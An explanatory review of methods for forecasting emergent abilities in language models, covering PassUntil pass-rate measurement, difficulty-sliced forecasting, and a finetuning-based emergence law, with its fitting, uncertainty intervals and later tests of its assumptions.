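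Stopping at step 2 and forecasting p_vocab would avoid the need to account for the wrong options, but p_vocab can track accuracy less closely. Wu and Lo compared a squared-error score built from p_vocab with one built from p_choices. On BIG-Bench's Persian-QA task, the p_vocab score rose without a sharp bend and was easier to extrapolate, but its correlation with accuracy was only 0.60, against 0.88 for the p_choices score. On MMLU the correlations were close, at 0.96 and 0.99, but the p_vocab score had a flat stretch and a sharp rise.

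### Measuring very small pass rates

Another approach keeps the all-or-nothing score and measures it more finely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that a smooth substitute doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact match itself, which is what evaluators want to know about. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question again and again, with some randomness in its choice of words, until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is

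PU = r/K

If r = 1 and the first success comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.00005. An ordinary test with one attempt per question would almost certainly record a zero. Hu and colleagues set r at 1 or 2 to save time and stopped trying a question after 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 for programming problems.

The formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the pass rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. But the estimate is too high on average when r is small, because an occasional early success makes it very large. For a true pass rate of 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000 with r = 1 and about 2 in 1,000 with r = 2. A larger r reduces the error but requires proportionally more attempts.

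Fine measurement allows a forecast because theory suggests what shape the pass rate should follow. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token falls as a power of model size with the same exponent α, and that it would eventually reach zero, since a strong enough model could solve the problem. Multiplying the tokens together then gives

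PU ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, log(−log PU) = log c − α log N. OpenAI had used the logarithm of the pass rate in a similar way for GPT-4. Given c and α, a forecaster can solve for the size N at which the pass rate reaches any chosen level. For a pass rate of 10%, that size is N = (c/2.30)^(1/α).

To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and the other on code and general text. They fitted the law to the six smaller models and forecast the pass rate of the largest. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and an answer passes only if the program passes all its tests. Date Understanding includes questions such as what yesterday's date was, and Emoji Movie involves naming the film that a row of emojis depicts. One forecast came from a single curve for the whole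 test, and the other from a separate curve for each question, supplemented by the model's loss on the correct answer for questions that small models almost never passed.

| Task and training text | Actual pass rate | One curve for the whole test | One curve per question | Error with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
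| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues report in their abstract is the smallest of the four. The extrapolation was also short. Judging by model size and amount of training text, the 2.4-billion-parameter model used about 2.5 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. On Emoji Movie and Date Understanding, that model still passed less than 1% of the time, so an ordinary test would have shown it failing too. The experiment confirms that pass rates too low for ordinary tests to detect follow a regular curve over this range. It doesn't test whether extending the curve would predict the model size at which an ordinary test score starts to rise sharply.

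The method needs the most attempts where it is most useful, because a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 attempts to detect. For the 41 questions in the Emoji Movie test, that means up to 4.1 million answers from each model, compared with 41 in an ordinary test. The method also needs an automatic check of every answer and a task on which guessing never succeeds, because at such low pass rates a few lucky guesses would hide any real progress. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the original 50 films because their titles were common words, such as "It", that a small model could produce by accident.

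Some abilities also grow faster than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the line of log(−log PU) against log N bent downward, meaning the pass rate rose at an increasing speed, which they call accelerated emergence. A straight line fitted to the small models would predict that such an ability emerges later than it does. On the other three tasks, the smallest models did not succeed once in 100,000 attempts, leaving too few points for a proper fit.

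The need to get many steps right can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the law at its own rate, the pass rate for all the steps together bends the other way, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest instead that a large network contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one which improves quickly with size overtakes one which improves slowly. If the best mechanism determines the pass rate, the line bends downward, as observed. A curve with two mechanisms fits their data better than the straight line, but it has more parameters, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial. They fitted these curves after the fact rather than forecasting them.

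### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

PassUntil doesn't suit tests on which guesses often succeed. For multiple-choice tests, Wu and Lo split the questions by difficulty to see whether performance was changing while the overall score stayed flat. They ran 56 open models on six tasks that show emergence, including MMLU, Persian-QA and BIG-Bench's arithmetic task. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p (p_choices) is the correct option's share of the probability the model assigns to all the options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even split over four options scores −0.56. A question's difficulty is its average score over all the models below the emergence threshold, which Wu and Lo located by eye. They then sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups from easiest to hardest.

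As compute grew, scores on the hardest questions followed a U shape, falling and then rising. Scores on the easiest questions followed an inverted U, rising and then falling, before improving steadily. Below the threshold, the two patterns roughly offset each other, so the average over all questions stayed flat. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions started improving again. Wu and Lo did not find these opposing patterns on three tasks without emergence, where most groups of questions improved with compute.

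One of the hardest MMLU questions asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave it 18% on average, the lowest of the four options, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be a better completion without the "doesn't". A model that knows some physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses. One of the easiest questions asks which food comes from cacao seeds. In the Pythia family, whose models all trained on the same text, the 70-million-parameter model gave chocolate 37%, the 160-million model 71% and the 1-billion model only 32%. Wu and Lo compare this rise and fall to double descent, a pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They take both explanations, overlooked negation and double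 descent, from earlier work on other tasks and don't test them directly.

The grouping is open to doubt because the small models used to define difficulty also supply the curves. Some questions may count as easy only because small models happened to favour the right letter. Wu and Lo's example of an easy question asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, with options running from 90% down to 30%. Small models gave the options probabilities of 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, in that order. This may reflect knowledge of the history, but a bias towards early letters or large numbers would give the same result. When Wu and Lo replaced p_choices with p_vocab, the declines disappeared on the arithmetic task and Persian-QA. On those two tasks, at least, the U shapes reflect how models divide probability among the options, in line with what Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues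 found about wrong answers.

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting procedure called Slice-and-Sandwich, which uses only models below the threshold:

1. Divide the questions into three groups by difficulty and set the middle group aside.
2. Fit a curve of score against the logarithm of compute for each remaining group, a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions and a quadratic for the hard ones.
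3. Extend both curves past the threshold and take their average as the forecast for the whole test.
4. Convert this forecast into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models, shifted so that their average predicted accuracy equals the true one.

The thresholds were about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs for MMLU, 6 × 10^22 for arithmetic and 2 × 10^23 for Persian-QA. Wu and Lo compared Slice-and-Sandwich with the usual approach of fitting an S-shaped curve directly to accuracy. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise. On arithmetic, the S-curve did reasonably well but did not predict that the rise would speed up. On an analogies task, the S-curve predicted flat accuracy, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise that was somewhat too large. Wu and Lo present these results as plots, without error figures.

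The procedure assumes part of what it forecasts. A quadratic fitted to the bottom of a U has to rise afterwards, and Wu and Lo chose the shapes of the curves after seeing how the larger models performed. More flexible polynomials forecast poorly. Wu and Lo also needed the larger models to locate the threshold, which determined which models counted as small. They tested lower cutoffs, down to 40% of the threshold compute. Most forecasts kept their shape, but on MMLU the fifth-degree curve failed at a cutoff of 2 × 10^22 FLOPs and recovered at a lower one, which suggests that a few models can change the result. Wu and Lo leave to later work the question of how early a forecaster could stop and still be confident that a rise is coming.

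## Predicting emergence by finetuning on fractions of the task data

Because few-shot scores stay flat before emergence, Snell and colleagues take checkpoints that score at chance, finetune each one on examples of the task, and check which then score above chance. Stronger checkpoints need fewer examples to rise above chance. The researchers measure this trade-off with hundreds or thousands of examples and extrapolate to the five or so in a few-shot prompt.

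### The finetuning runs

Snell and colleagues' four main tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. For the fit, they used only checkpoints from a single training run of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, ranging from 10 billion to 1 trillion training tokens. The few-shot scores of these checkpoints stay at or near chance on all four tests. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models pass the emergence points, so Snell and colleagues left them out of the fit and used them to check the predictions.

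They finetuned every checkpoint on the full training set and on random fractions of it. They also ran the experiment on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, with three of Meta's LLaMA 2 models. The number of runs in the table is calculated from the checkpoints and fractions they list and excludes trial runs for choosing settings.

| Test | Models finetuned | Smallest fraction | Examples in the few-shot prompt | Finetuning runs |
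|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6 checkpoints | 1/16 | 5 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 8 checkpoints | 1/32 | 6 | 104 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9 checkpoints | 1/32 | 7 | 153 |
| CoLA | 9 checkpoints | 1/128 | 5 | 189 |
| APPS | 3 finished models | 1/256 | 2 | 57 |

A fit needs checkpoints on both sides of the elbow. On some tests, full finetuning lifted even the checkpoint trained on 42 billion tokens well above chance, so Snell and colleagues added up to three earlier ones. The data fractions also have to be as small as possible, because the goal is to predict performance with only a handful of examples. Snell and colleagues halved the data repeatedly, then added fractions such as 3/32 near the smallest amount at which the 3-billion-parameter run still showed an elbow. With less data than that, every checkpoint scores at chance, so no elbow is visible. For MMLU, 1/16 of the data is about 880 questions, and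 on the other tests the smallest useful subsets often contained a few hundred examples. They used two random subsets for each fraction because the choice of examples can affect the result.

MMLU has no training set, so they trained on its test questions and measured scores on its validation questions. For GSM8K, they trained the models on written-out solutions so that the models would produce their reasoning before the answer. They always updated all the model's weights and held out a tenth of the training examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

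Finetuned scores, like few-shot scores, stay flat and then rise, but the elbow, where the rise begins, comes at a higher loss, in a weaker model. More finetuning data shifts the elbow to even weaker models. On CoLA, the full training set shifts it past the weakest checkpoint, so it is visible only with smaller fractions of the data. The shift also appears on APPS, where the few-shot success rate is 0.04% for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models and 0.16% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

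### The same shift in other model families

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) aims to compare old and new models fairly, using 56 base models from many developers, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Finetuning every model on the same task data shrank the gap to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the newer models did better mostly because they had more practice at these kinds of question during pretraining.

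They then took the older models and located the MMLU emergence point at several stages of finetuning:

| Finetuning examples | Emergence point (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 |

The compute needed falls by a factor of 23. The finetuning questions came from other multiple-choice tests, so the models were not memorising MMLU. The shift is also clearly not specific to OpenLLaMA. But it is uneven, since going from 6,400 to 16,000 examples cuts the compute fivefold and the next fourfold increase in data only halves it. Four points from a mixture of model families are a poor basis for a formula, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not use them to forecast few-shot emergence.

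Their results also suggest that part of what emerges on MMLU, and part of what finetuning teaches, is skill at the multiple-choice format, which a model can learn from questions on quite different subjects. The test usually lists four options and asks for one. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, the gap between old and new models nearly vanished, and scores rose more smoothly with compute.

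A developer who adds question-and-answer data to pretraining will probably make few-shot emergence happen earlier, so a forecast based on checkpoints from before the change would predict it too late. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends finetuning every model on a task before ranking them, which removes differences in how much pretraining prepared them for it. A forecaster of few-shot emergence can't remove these differences, because that preparation partly determines the few-shot score.

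### Teaching an ability or surfacing one

Snell and colleagues say they do not know why finetuning moves the elbow. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have brought about later, or bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't use when prompted. To narrow this down, they tried other ways of adapting the OpenLLaMA models to MMLU.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A 4,000-by-4,000 weight matrix has 16 million entries. A rank-1 correction to it is the product of one column and one row, so it has only 8,000 adjustable values. Snell and colleagues tried ranks 1, 2, 4 and 64, and even rank 1 moved the elbow about as far as full finetuning.

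Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains eight artificial inputs, which need not correspond to real words, and puts them before every question. This had almost no effect on the elbow, although it raised the scores of models already past it. Removing the five worked examples from the prompt made no meaningful difference either.

On this evidence, moving the elbow may require changing the model's weights, though Snell and colleagues call for more tests. Larger prefixes made training unstable, so prefix tuning could have failed to move the elbow because of the training procedure rather than the method itself. Prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples might also move the elbow, even though prompts with five did not. All these comparisons use MMLU, where the multiple-choice format accounts for part of the difficulty.

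The small size of the rank-1 LoRA change suggests that the ability was already there, but doesn't settle the question. A rank-1 correction to all of a large model's dozens of big matrices has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values, which is enough to store something new. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result with far fewer trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully finetuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

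A more direct approach is to measure how much a model learns on the way to its final score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical before finetuning, and that more data improves the score in both cases. They propose a quantity called excess description length:

EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n × L_test

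Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the model's total loss on the training examples as it first sees them, and the second term is the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference measures what the model learned from the training data that it can apply to other examples.

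Suppose two models both start at a loss of 1.4 nats per answer and end at 0.6 after 100 examples. The first drops to 0.6 after five examples, so its total excess is about 5 × 0.8 = 4 nats. The second improves steadily throughout, so its excess averages 0.4 nats per example, or 40 nats in total. Their scores before and after are the same, but the first model probably already had most of the ability. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, and found that surfacing an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example were often enough to surface an ability.

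The OpenLLaMA checkpoints needed hundreds of examples, which by that standard suggests some teaching, but the number of examples only roughly indicates how much information they contain. A better test would measure the excess for checkpoints on either side of a finetuned elbow.

The two explanations can both be partly right. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) separates them on the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence, by comparing an untrained network, a pretrained network with fixed weights and a small trainable output layer, and a fully finetuned network. Information already usable after pretraining contributed 12 to 19 percentage points of accuracy, with little dependence on model size. Finetuning added another 8 to 21 points, and it added more in larger models.

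The explanation matters to a forecaster because the method extrapolates, assuming that whatever happens with 500 finetuning examples also happens, more weakly, with five examples in a prompt. If finetuning on 500 examples mostly teaches the model something new, while a prompt can only draw out what it has already learned, the trend might change somewhere between five and 500 examples. Finetuning runs with 500 or more examples would not reveal that change.

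### The emergence law

The forecast rests on two formulas. The first describes how the score depends on pretraining loss for one fixed amount of finetuning data:

Perf = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Perf is the score on the task, and L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss. E is the elbow, the loss at which the score begins to rise (in scaling laws for the loss itself, E stands for the lowest achievable loss). When the loss is above E, the maximum is zero and the score is B, its minimum. Below E, the score rises by A for every nat the loss falls, so the curve has the shape of a ReLU.

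An exponential curve describes the scores after emergence well but has no definite starting point, so Snell and colleagues chose the ReLU, which has one. The ReLU fits a sharp corner even where the real scores bend gently, so the corner's position depends partly on how many strong checkpoints the fit includes.

The second formula is the emergence law, which describes how the elbow moves with the number of finetuning examples, D:

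E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The exponent α applies to log D, not to D. If it applied to D, log(D^α) would equal α × log D, and the elbow would follow a straight line against log D. C is the elbow at a single example, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The constant k sets how far the elbow moves as data increases, and α sets the shape of the curve. With α above 1 and k positive, each doubling of the data moves the elbow further than the previous doubling did. Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the value of k.

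No one observes an elbow directly. Each finetuning run gives one score, for one checkpoint and one number of examples. Snell and colleagues therefore put the second formula inside the first and fit everything at once:

Perf = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

This leaves five unknowns, A, B, k, α and C, for all the runs on a task. Sharing them helps with small fractions, where perhaps only the last one or two checkpoints rise above chance, because the fit can take their slope and floor from larger fractions. But it also assumes that all the curves rise at the same rate. If scores rose more slowly after finetuning on little data, the fit would wrongly attribute part of that slowness to a later elbow.

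The fit minimises the squared gap between actual and predicted scores, weighting each run inversely to its number of examples. A run on 1/16 of the data counts sixteen times as much as one on the full set. On MMLU, the two smallest fractions, 1/16 and 3/32, receive about 57% of the total weight of the finetuning runs. They deserve the emphasis because they lie closest to the few-shot case, but an unlucky subset can also distort the fit most at these sizes. To avoid settling on a poor fit, Snell and colleagues evaluated a grid of about 3.8 million combinations of the five unknowns, refined the best 100,000 with a standard optimisation algorithm and kept the best result.

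The few-shot scores of the pre-emergence checkpoints can go into the fit too. All of them are near chance, which at least says that the few-shot elbow lies at a lower loss than theirs. There is a complication, because finetuning raises the floor as well as moving the elbow. Even a weak model learns which answer is most common. On GSM8K, always giving the most frequent answer in the training set scores 2.6%. An optional offset, Δ, allows for this:

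Perf = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B + Δ × F

F is 1 for a finetuned model and 0 for a prompted one, so the finetuned floor is B + Δ and the few-shot floor is B.

Snell and colleagues forecast the emergence point by evaluating the fitted law at D_0, the low-data limit. D_0 is a small number of examples, by default the number in the few-shot prompt. For MMLU, the predicted emergence point is E(5).

### A worked example with invented numbers

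Suppose the fit gives k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.80, using natural logarithms. For 4,000 examples, log D is 8.29 and 8.29^1.5 is 23.9. The elbow is therefore at 0.02 × 23.9 + 1.80 = 2.28 nats. It is at 2.11 nats for 500 examples and 1.84 nats for the five examples in the prompt.

Suppose also that the test has four options, so B = 0.25, and that A = 1, or 100 percentage points per nat. If we ignore the offset, a checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 nats would score 53% after finetuning on 4,000 examples and 36% after finetuning on 500. With five examples in its prompt, it would score 25%, the same as guessing. That score alone doesn't show how close the checkpoint is to the few-shot elbow, but the two finetuned scores help to place the elbow at a loss 0.16 nats lower.

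But other curves fit the same elbows. The table compares the invented law with two alternatives that pass through the same points at 500 and 4,000 examples. One is the law with α = 1, which is a straight line in log D, and the other is the law with α = 3.

| Examples | Elbow, straight line (α = 1) | Elbow, α = 1.5 | Elbow, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 2,000 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
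| 1,000 | 2.17 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 500 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.84 | 1.99 |

Between 500 and 4,000 examples, the straight line stays within 0.003 nats of the law. At a slope of 100 points per nat, that changes the score by 0.3 percentage points, far less than the noise on a test of 1,500 questions. At five examples, the two are 0.103 nats apart. If the law with α = 1.5 were true, a straight-line prediction would fail Snell and colleagues' criterion, which allows an error of 0.1 nats. A prediction from the curve with α = 3 would also fail, because it would put emergence 0.15 nats too early.

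The data covers finetuning on 4,000 examples down to 500, and the forecast extends the curve from 500 down to five, which is more than twice the range of the data on a logarithmic scale. Finetuning on 250 or 125 examples would separate the candidates better, but only if the available checkpoints are strong enough to show an elbow there.

### Choosing the curve and the low-data limit

Snell and colleagues compared the emergence law with a plain power law, E(D) = k × D^α + C, on all four main tests. The emergence law, which includes a logarithm, generally predicted best. The plain power law tends to flatten too soon as D shrinks. In the invented example, a plain power law with an exponent of one half, drawn through the elbows at 500 and 4,000 examples, would predict a few-shot elbow at 2.03 instead of 1.84. Leaving out the offset Δ, and with it the few-shot scores, made predictions only slightly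 worse.

This comparison is weaker evidence for the formula than it may seem, because it used the known emergence points of the same four tests on which Snell and colleagues report their successes. Someone forecasting a new ability would not know its emergence point. Snell and colleagues chose a power of a logarithm because it fits, and no theory singles out that form. The law that Hu and colleagues use for pass rates at least follows from assumptions about the loss on each token.

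They also varied the low-data limit, trying D_0 = 1, N, 2N and 10N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt. N usually gave the best prediction, and other values below 10N changed the accuracy very little. How much the choice matters depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In the invented example, the elbow is at 1.80 for one example, 1.84 for five and 1.95 for fifty, so choosing 10N instead of N would shift the forecast by 0.11 nats. With α = 3, the same change would shift it by only 0.03, because a curve with a high exponent is nearly flat at the low end.

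Setting D_0 to N treats five examples in a prompt as equivalent to finetuning on five examples, although the two work differently. This is a convention, supported mainly by the fact that the resulting predictions were close on four tests. It also can't cover a prompt without examples, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. On MMLU, five worked examples and none give about the same elbow. That fits a law that is nearly flat at the low end, but it would also fit the view that the law doesn't apply to prompts at all.

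### Estimating the uncertainty

Several curves can fit the same runs, so Snell and colleagues report a range of emergence points along with the best fit. Their main technique for finding this range is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples possible values of the curve's parameters, choosing values that fit the runs well more often. Before taking the runs into account, they treat all parameter values as equally likely. They collected 100,000 samples, calculated the few-shot elbow for each, and used the middle 90% of these elbows as the range.

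A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much more weight the program gives to better fits. A fit whose error exceeds the best fit's by d gets a relative weight of exp(−d/T). If d is 0.0001, the weight is 37% at T = 0.0001 but about 0.005% at T = 0.00001. Snell and colleagues found the sampler extremely unstable without tuning, so they tried seven temperatures between 10^−3 and 10^−9 and kept the highest one at which the samples still centred on the best fit. This practical rule does not estimate the noise in the runs. Because the width of the interval depends in part on the chosen temperature, a 90% interval is not guaranteed to contain the true point nine times in ten.

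As a check, they used the bootstrap, which needs no temperature. It draws at random from the existing runs, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and fits the law again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the forecast depends on particular runs. They drew runs on small fractions more often, to match the weighting in the main fit. The two techniques mostly gave similar intervals.

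Neither technique covers every source of error. Both assume a form for the law, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about that form, such as whether to use a logarithm or a plain power law. Both also use checkpoints from a single pretraining run, so resampling the finetuning results can't measure how much the elbow might vary between runs on the same data.

### Later tests of the assumptions

The original experiments are still the standard reference for the method two years later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, presents the emergence law as an example of forecasting by intervening in training, and repeats the 2024 figure of up to four times the compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites the law and PassUntil as earlier answers to the problem of emergence. The more informative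 later work tests the method's assumptions.

One such assumption is that checkpoints from partway through a run can replace separately trained models, which reduces the compute the method needs. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models fully trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints saved at the same token counts during a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general and mathematics tests, and *EvoLM* warns against substituting them for fully trained small models. However, it compares models at equal token counts, whereas the emergence law compares them at equal loss. A checkpoint lacks the small final adjustments of a finished run, so it may do worse only because its loss is higher. The result is therefore a serious problem for forecasts stated in tokens or FLOPs, but less so for forecasts stated in terms of loss.

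*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) examines checkpoints of three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and argues that very long pretraining makes a model respond less well to finetuning. The last OpenLLaMA checkpoint had seen more than 300 tokens per parameter. Only the latest checkpoints rise above chance when finetuned on the smallest fractions of the data, so the elbows for those fractions depend on them. If these checkpoints responded too weakly to finetuning, the elbows would appear at too low a loss, and the law would forecast few-shot emergence later than it actually occurs.

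The choice of finetuning settings could distort the curve similarly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained very small models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, and tried to recover the scaling law for their loss. No law was visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but it appeared with 64 and was accurate with 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to the settings. Snell and colleagues ran a small search for each task and report one combination for all checkpoints and fractions. The comparison is loose, because their models are about a hundred times larger and finetuning isn't pretraining. Still, if the weakest checkpoints needed different settings from the strongest, some of the apparent shift in the elbow would come from poor tuning.

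The most basic assumption is that a checkpoint's pretraining loss is enough to predict its abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even with different designs and tokenizers, provided that they have the same pretraining data. When the data differs, models with nearly the same loss can have different abilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how Elhady and colleagues continued to train Llama 2 on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, with one version seeing only the new language and another also seeing 20% English. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on the new language but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the version with English improved by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other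 never made a similar jump.

Elhady and colleagues traced the difference to learning from the prompt. When trained without English, the model lost almost all of its ability within the first 2,000 steps to learn a pattern from worked examples, and this did not show up in the loss. This is especially awkward for the emergence law because few-shot scores depend on learning from the prompt, while a finetuned model can do a task without it. In a model with this damage, finetuning might move the elbow as usual, and the law would then predict a few-shot emergence that doesn't happen.

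Differences in pretraining data are also what developers most want to evaluate in advance. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) built 50 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the data and the training objective, and tried to predict which of any two would do better after finetuning. It was unclear how well perplexity would predict this among models of one size. They devised other indicators from pretraining that cut the rate of wrong predictions by more than half.

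Snell and colleagues deal with this by fitting a separate law for each data set. They compared the first and second versions of OpenLLaMA. The two versions have different tokenizers and were trained on different mixtures of text, so the researchers measured the loss of both on held-out web pages from C4. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they correctly predicted that the second version would emerge on MMLU at a higher C4 loss than the first. They take this as a sign that the second version's data is better, and propose the method as a way to choose between data sets with little compute before training large models.

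An elbow at a higher C4 loss means that the model doesn't need to predict web pages as well before it can answer the questions. But a data set with more computer code and less web text might also lower the C4 loss more slowly, so the model could need just as much compute to reach its elbow. To find out which data set gets the model to its elbow with less compute, a developer would also have to forecast how fast each one lowers the C4 loss.

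## How close the predictions came, and how far in advance

Snell and colleagues compare each predicted emergence point with an observed one, which is also estimated from a fit. They fit a ReLU to the few-shot scores of all the OpenLLaMA checkpoints, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and take its elbow as the true emergence point. The prediction uses only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. They give a range of uncertainty for the predicted point but not for the observed one.

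Researchers have other ways to define the moment an ability appears. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) mentions two from earlier work, the steepest part of the curve and the first score above a set threshold. Its own method fits three straight segments to the curve and uses the point where the first two meet, much like the elbow of a ReLU. These definitions can differ enough to matter here. If accuracy on a four-option test starts at 25% and rises by one percentage point for every 0.01-nat drop in loss, a 30% threshold puts emergence 0.05 nats later than the elbow.

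Three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had already passed the observed elbow on GSM8K, so the main GSM8K prediction is, strictly, an estimate of emergence that had just happened. A forecaster without the larger models would still have counted these checkpoints as pre-emergence, because all three score below 3%.

### Predicted and observed losses

The first four rows of the table are the main tests. The last two come from a comparison of pretraining data sets, for which Snell and colleagues measured loss on C4 web pages. A predicted loss above the observed one means the forecast was too early, because the ability emerged only in a stronger model than predicted.

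| Test | Predicted (nats) | Observed (nats) | Difference | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | +0.022 | too early |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | +0.041 | too early |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | +0.003 | slightly too early |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | −0.064 | too late |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA version 1, C4 loss | 2.254 | 2.226 | +0.028 | too early |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA version 2, C4 loss | 2.311 | 2.318 | −0.007 | slightly too late |

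All six errors are within the 0.1-nat threshold for success. The largest error is on CoLA, the only late forecast among the main four. Late forecasts are worse than early ones for safety planning because the ability appears in a weaker model than expected.

### How often the intervals contained the observed point

Snell and colleagues gave each prediction two 90% intervals, one from MCMC sampling and one from the bootstrap.

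| Test | Observed | MCMC interval | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003, inside | 1.978 to 2.036, inside |
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869, outside | 1.818 to 1.871, outside |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843, inside | 1.723 to 1.863, inside |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804, outside | 1.738 to 1.798, outside |
| MMLU, version 1, C4 loss | 2.226 | 2.207 to 2.261, inside | 2.183 to 2.250, inside |
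| MMLU, version 2, C4 loss | 2.318 | 2.264 to 2.320, inside | 2.249 to 2.311, outside |

The MCMC interval contains the observed point in four of the six cases, and the bootstrap interval does in three. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the observed point and the cases were independent, four or fewer of the six would contain it about 11% of the time, and three or fewer about 1.6% of the time. The MCMC result is therefore compatible with 90% coverage, but the bootstrap intervals look too narrow.

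The cases aren't independent, however. The two rows for MMLU with version 1 cover the same models on the same test, with the loss measured on different text. Both intervals miss on one scale and hit on the other. The MMLU intervals miss by only 0.011 and 0.004 nats, which a small error in the observed point could explain. The CoLA misses, of 0.029 and 0.035 nats, are harder to explain that way. Even six hits out of six would have been weak evidence that the intervals are reliable, because intervals that are right only 70% of the time would still achieve that in about 12% of such trials.

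For GSM8K, the best-fit prediction of 2.006 lies outside its own MCMC interval, which ends at 2.003, so the best fit is evidently not typical of the plausible curves that MCMC sampled. The median of the sampled emergence points is 1.937. A forecaster who reported the median would have been 0.047 nats too late instead of 0.022 too early, though both predictions count as successes.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026) studied this kind of ambiguity in scaling laws for the loss. The standard fitting procedure starts a local search from many combinations of parameter values and keeps the best result. On four published data sets, they looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one the procedure returned. The curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 when extended to 300 times the largest training compute.

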